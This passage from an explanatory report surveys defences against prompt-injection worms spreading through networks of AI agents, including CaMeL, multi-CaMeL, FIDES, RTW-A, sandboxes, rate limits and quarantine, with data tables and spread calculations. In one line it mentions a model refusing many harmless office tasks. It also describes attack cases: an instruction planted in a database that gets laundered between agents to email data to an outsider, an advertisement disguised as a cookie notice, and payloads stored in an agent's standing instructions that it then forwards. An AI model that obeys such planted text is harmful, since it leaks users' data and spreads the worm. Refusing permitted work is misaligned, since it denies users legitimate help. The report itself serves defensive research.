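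Segmentation may confine an outbreak without stopping it. If it cuts an agent's contacts from five per cycle to two, and each contact has a 63% chance of passing on the infection, an infected agent still causes 1.26 new infections per cycle on average. The worm can spread within its segment but not easily beyond it.

### Keeping data separate from instructions

An agent that has to read strangers' text can keep that text away from the model that makes its decisions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later design based on it, explains, the work proceeds like this:

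1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a short program for the task.
2. A separate model with no tools reads the outside text and extracts whatever the program asks for, such as a date.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, records the provenance of each value, and checks a set of policies before using any tool.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to be sent to Julie. The planning model writes a program that sends one message, to Julie. A request hidden in the notes to copy in an outsider cannot add a second message, because the planning model never receives the notes.

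This protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) applied CaMeL to each of three agents: a coordinator, one that searched a database and one that sent messages. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The instruction didn't change the coordinator's plan, but the coordinator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the outside email to its plan.

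The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also prove that any team of two or more agents is vulnerable to it if one of their tools returns untrusted data and the agents can use one tool's result when calling another. Securing each agent separately is therefore not enough.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction, and the software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested it on 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. These standard attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the design's main advantage for the best models is its guarantee.

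The guarantee reduces the number of ordinary tasks that agents complete:

| Model | Office tasks, no CaMeL | Office tasks, multi-CaMeL | Industrial tasks, no CaMeL | Industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 53% | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 25% | 81% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 27% | 76% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 28% | 7% | 64% | 27% |

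With isolation, GPT-5.5 lost 21 points on the office tasks and Fable 5 lost 20 on the industrial ones, so Peters-Gill and colleagues are generous in calling the loss modest for the strongest models. Fable 5's office scores are also low because it refused many harmless tasks. On the 45 office tasks it did not refuse, its success rate fell only from 91% to 84%.

Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. This is a serious limitation for cooperating agents, whose next step often depends on what another agent reports. For example, a coding agent cannot plan its repairs until it has read the testing agent's findings.

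### Looser designs and harder settings

A system can track where its data came from without fixing the whole plan in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels each piece of data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. The agent plans one step at a time, and FIDES hides untrusted data from the planning model when reading it would restrict what the agent could do next. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, a set of office tasks with planted attacks. Even with the policies switched off, it reduced task completion by 6.3%.

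The choice of policy can matter more than the mechanism that enforces it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo. The first, taken from FIDES, blocks consequential actions whenever the model's input contains untrusted text. The second checks the provenance of each action and its details. Agents completed 33% of ordinary tasks under the first policy, 63% under the second, and 84% with only AgentDojo's built-in defence.

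Fixed plans are even harder to use when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches for everything the screen might show. A typical plan grew to about 40 branches, compared with four for an AgentDojo task. They report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but that figure allows five attempts at each task and counts the best one. On a single attempt, the isolated version completed 28% of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation.

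Attackers could still influence which branch the agent took. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its plan included a step for closing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the page's code and asking a second model, but versions of the attack got past both.

Nobody seems to have tested these designs against a self-copying payload. Multi-CaMeL assumes a strict hierarchy in which each agent takes requests from one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave networks of equals, such as OpenClaw agents in a shared channel, for later work. They also acknowledge that their software can miss some indirect ways for untrusted data to affect a value.

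### Blocking commands or discarding file changes

OpenClaw already includes two controls that do not depend on the model's judgement. Its owner can restrict the commands the agent may run, either to a short approved list or to none at all. The owner can also run the agent's tools in a sandbox, which discards any file changes when the session ends. Zhang and colleagues tested both controls against AgentWorm on four models:

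| Stage of infection | No control | Commands restricted | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload stored in standing instructions | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Harmful action carried out | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Payload sent to others | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting commands left storage and spread almost unchanged because OpenClaw edits files and sends messages through separate tools. But the worm's official success rate fell to zero, because success required all three stages. An owner who looked only at that rate would think the worm was gone, even though most of the agents were silently carrying it.

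The sandbox worked because AgentWorm depends on the agent's standing instructions. The agent could still change them, but the sandbox discarded the change when the session ended. This protection comes from how the sandbox handles files, so it should hold for any model as long as the sandbox is sound.

This result may not hold for every worm. The researchers checked for spread only after the payload would normally have been in the agent's files. A payload that gets the agent to forward it at once does not need to last beyond the session, as Zha and Wang's permissions test showed.

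### Why operators leave the sandbox off

Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub in April 2026 for public OpenClaw configuration files and found 82 that they could read. None enabled the sandbox, and only three restricted the agent's commands, but 51 of the 82 (62%) required a login to connect to the agent. A login keeps strangers from controlling the agent directly, but AgentWorm arrives in messages that the agent reads after its owner has logged in.

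The sample included templates and old backups as well as 14 active deployments, and careful owners may be less likely to publish their settings, so it can't show that none of the 40,000 active copies uses a sandbox. It is still strong evidence that few people use one. If even 5% did, there would be only about a 1.5% chance of finding no examples in a random sample of 82.

The default settings are probably the main reason. OpenClaw ships with the sandbox off, its documentation doesn't feature it prominently, and the two largest collections of community templates contain no settings files that would turn it on. Zhang and colleagues recommend turning it on by default.

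Owners who tried the related system for approving commands also had reasons to stop using it. The researchers found 14 reports of faults in it. In one, permanently approving a single harmless command also approved the program that runs all commands. In another, a security setting had no effect. One owner spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and went back to an older version.

### Controlling what returns from storage

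Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, lets agents keep writing files but controls when stored text can return to the model. It labels each file that outside text may have influenced and keeps the label between sessions. The rules depend on the kind of text:

- Standing instructions are locked while the agent is running, and the owner updates them through a separate, signed process.
- Work files stay writable. If outside text has influenced one, the model cannot read it while it has permission to take risky actions, although ordinary software can still check the file and report a limited result such as "valid".
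- New memories go into a waiting area. Software moves one into trusted memory only if it has an approved format, source, scope and expiry date. A customer's preferred phone number could pass, but a free-form instruction about future behaviour would not.
- Emails, web pages and other agents' messages remain readable. After reading one, the agent needs approval for risky actions, or loses them altogether, until its context is reset or something other than the model clears the text.

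If a mail agent files a stranger's email on Monday and retrieves it on Thursday, the email keeps its label throughout under RTW-A. The software then either withholds the email or lets the model read it without permission to send a reply on its own. If the model reads it, the payload might still influence the draft, but it could not send itself.

RTW-A blocked every attack that Zha and Wang had demonstrated on one of their three agent programs, and they report that ordinary work continued. They give no figures for completed tasks or delays, so we don't know how much RTW-A disrupts or slows that work. They also prove that a payload cannot pass from a file to the model and then to a risky action. The proof assumes that the software catches every such read and action, that no label is lost, that the starting files are clean, and that the model cannot clear its own labels. The result is unsurprising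 under those assumptions, and the hard part is building software that meets them.

RTW-A could slow some agents a lot, because it counts messages to other agents and outside systems as risky actions. A mail agent reads outside text all day. If it replies to 200 emails a day and a person takes 30 seconds to approve each reply, the approvals would take 100 minutes. An agent that mostly summarises documents for its owner would be slowed much less.

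### Slowing what agents send

A rate limit can slow a worm without identifying it. *Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) proposed limiting how quickly a computer could connect to machines it had not contacted recently. Computers normally connect to the same few machines repeatedly, while the fast worms of the time tried as many new ones as they could.

Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a throttle that let a computer connect freely to the last five addresses it had used. Connections to other addresses joined a queue, which released one address per second. If the queue reached 100, the throttle blocked all further connections. It stopped the Nimda worm in less than a second. Because it delayed unusual connections before blocking any, a false alarm usually caused only a short wait for the user.

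The throttle protects other machines rather than the one it runs on, so its effect depends on how many people install it. In the researchers' tests, worms spread much less when 75% of machines had it. Williamson's *Design, Implementation and Test of an Email Virus Throttle* applies the same idea to email, where an infected computer sends messages faster and to more varied addresses than a person does.

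A worm in an agent network may spread too slowly to trigger such a limit. AgentWorm's spread model assumes only five contacts per cycle, and those could be agents that the infected agent already messages every day. To stop the worm with contact limits alone, a network that cleaned half its infected agents per cycle would have to hold each agent to one contact per cycle. If it cleaned 5%, the limit would be about one contact every 12 cycles. A planner with nine workers could not do its job under either limit, but many agents could work with a stricter limit on new contacts than on regular ones.

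### Revoking credentials and quarantining agents

Cancelling an agent's credentials stops it from using the accounts they unlock. This works best when each agent has its own credentials. If ten agents share one key to the company's mail account, cancelling it also cuts off the nine healthy agents. Keys that expire after an hour limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy, but an infected agent can renew its own key, so the company also has to cancel the agent's right to renew. Responders may need to disconnect the machine before they cancel anything, as with the Tensorlake worm.

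Quarantine cuts off all of a suspect agent's connections. In a 2003 analysis of quarantine for internet worms, David Moore and colleagues treated its success as depending on how quickly it starts, what it blocks and how much of the network takes part. By AgentWorm's figures, an infected agent that makes one contact before quarantine causes 0.63 new infections on average, so the outbreak shrinks. If it makes two, it causes 1.26, and the outbreak grows. Quarantining agents one by one therefore works only if it usually happens before the second contact.

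Owners who miss that deadline could pause all messages between agents. With five contacts per cycle and no cleaning, one infection becomes about 300 after four cycles and more than 1,200 after five. To keep the worm below 1% of 40,000 agents, or 400, owners would have to pause messages within four cycles. That is four days if agents make contact once a day, but two hours if they do so every 30 minutes. Zha and Wang warn that a worm could reach every connected agent within minutes if scheduled tasks run often enough. Guan and colleagues' adaptive worm spread far more slowly, taking about five days to reach half of its 33 machines.

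A full pause also stops the agents' work, so owners will hesitate to order one on weak evidence. They could limit the disruption by deciding in advance which channels can close first. Pausing skill installations for an afternoon would inconvenience few people, but pausing customers' mail could be expensive.

### How many agents need a sandbox?

A network can stop a worm without isolating every agent. If a fraction f of agents have sandboxes and can neither catch nor pass on the worm, only 1 − f of an infected agent's contacts can become infected. Using the threshold from AgentWorm's spread model, the infection dies out when

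(1 − f)kp < g/(1 − g)

As before, k is contacts per cycle, p is the chance of infection per contact, and g is the share of infected agents that owners clean per cycle. With k = 5 and p = 0.63, kp is 3.15. If owners clean half the infected agents per cycle, the right-hand side is 1, so 1 − f, the share of agents without sandboxes, has to be below 1/3.15, or about 0.32. Sandboxing slightly more than 68% of agents is therefore enough. If owners clean only 5%, just over 98% of agents need sandboxes, which would leave fewer than 700 of the 40,000 OpenClaw agents without one.

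The last column shows the same calculation for a worm that succeeds only 5% of the time, roughly the best result that any payload achieved against the written warning in *Mind Viruses*:

| Infected agents cleaned per cycle | Sandboxes needed, p = 63% | Sandboxes needed, p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 79% |
| 10% | 96% | 56% |
| 25% | 89% | None |
| 50% | 68% | None |

Faster cleaning and a good warning can therefore replace many of the sandboxes, which is useful because some agents cannot work in one. The calculation places sandboxes at random, and a network would probably need fewer if it sandboxed its best-connected agents first. The calculation also assumes that sandboxed agents cannot forward a payload during a session. Zha and Wang's test suggests that they can, in which case the network would need more sandboxes.

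### What isolated agents lose

Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much useful work agents could do in the sandbox. Agents need lasting changes to learn and cooperate. An agent whose file changes vanish cannot remember that a customer prefers phone calls, improve its own instructions after a mistake, or leave finished code where a tester can find it.

Owners can avoid some of this loss by protecting only the most dangerous files. The first to protect are the standing instructions, where most infected agents in *Mind Viruses* kept their action payloads. Those files seldom need to change, so a person could review each proposed change. If ten agents each propose one change a week and each review takes three minutes, reviewing takes half an hour a week. Work files and memories change too often for human review, so automatic labels like RTW-A's would help most there. If the labels failed,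 a payload could survive in those files, but agents would be less likely to pass it on from there than from the standing instructions.

Isolation also depends on software that can have faults. A flaw in the sandbox could let a payload change the real files. Zhang and colleagues also warn that attackers might manipulate the labels that separate trusted from untrusted text. Owners still need to update the sandbox and check the protected files for unexpected changes.

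Even a perfect sandbox leaves open the channels that the agent needs for its job. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can check where the contents of an email came from before sending it, but only if somebody has written a policy that covers the case. Without one, CaMeL's text-reading model could copy a payload into a reply that the user requested, and the recipient's agent might obey the payload even though the protected agent would not.
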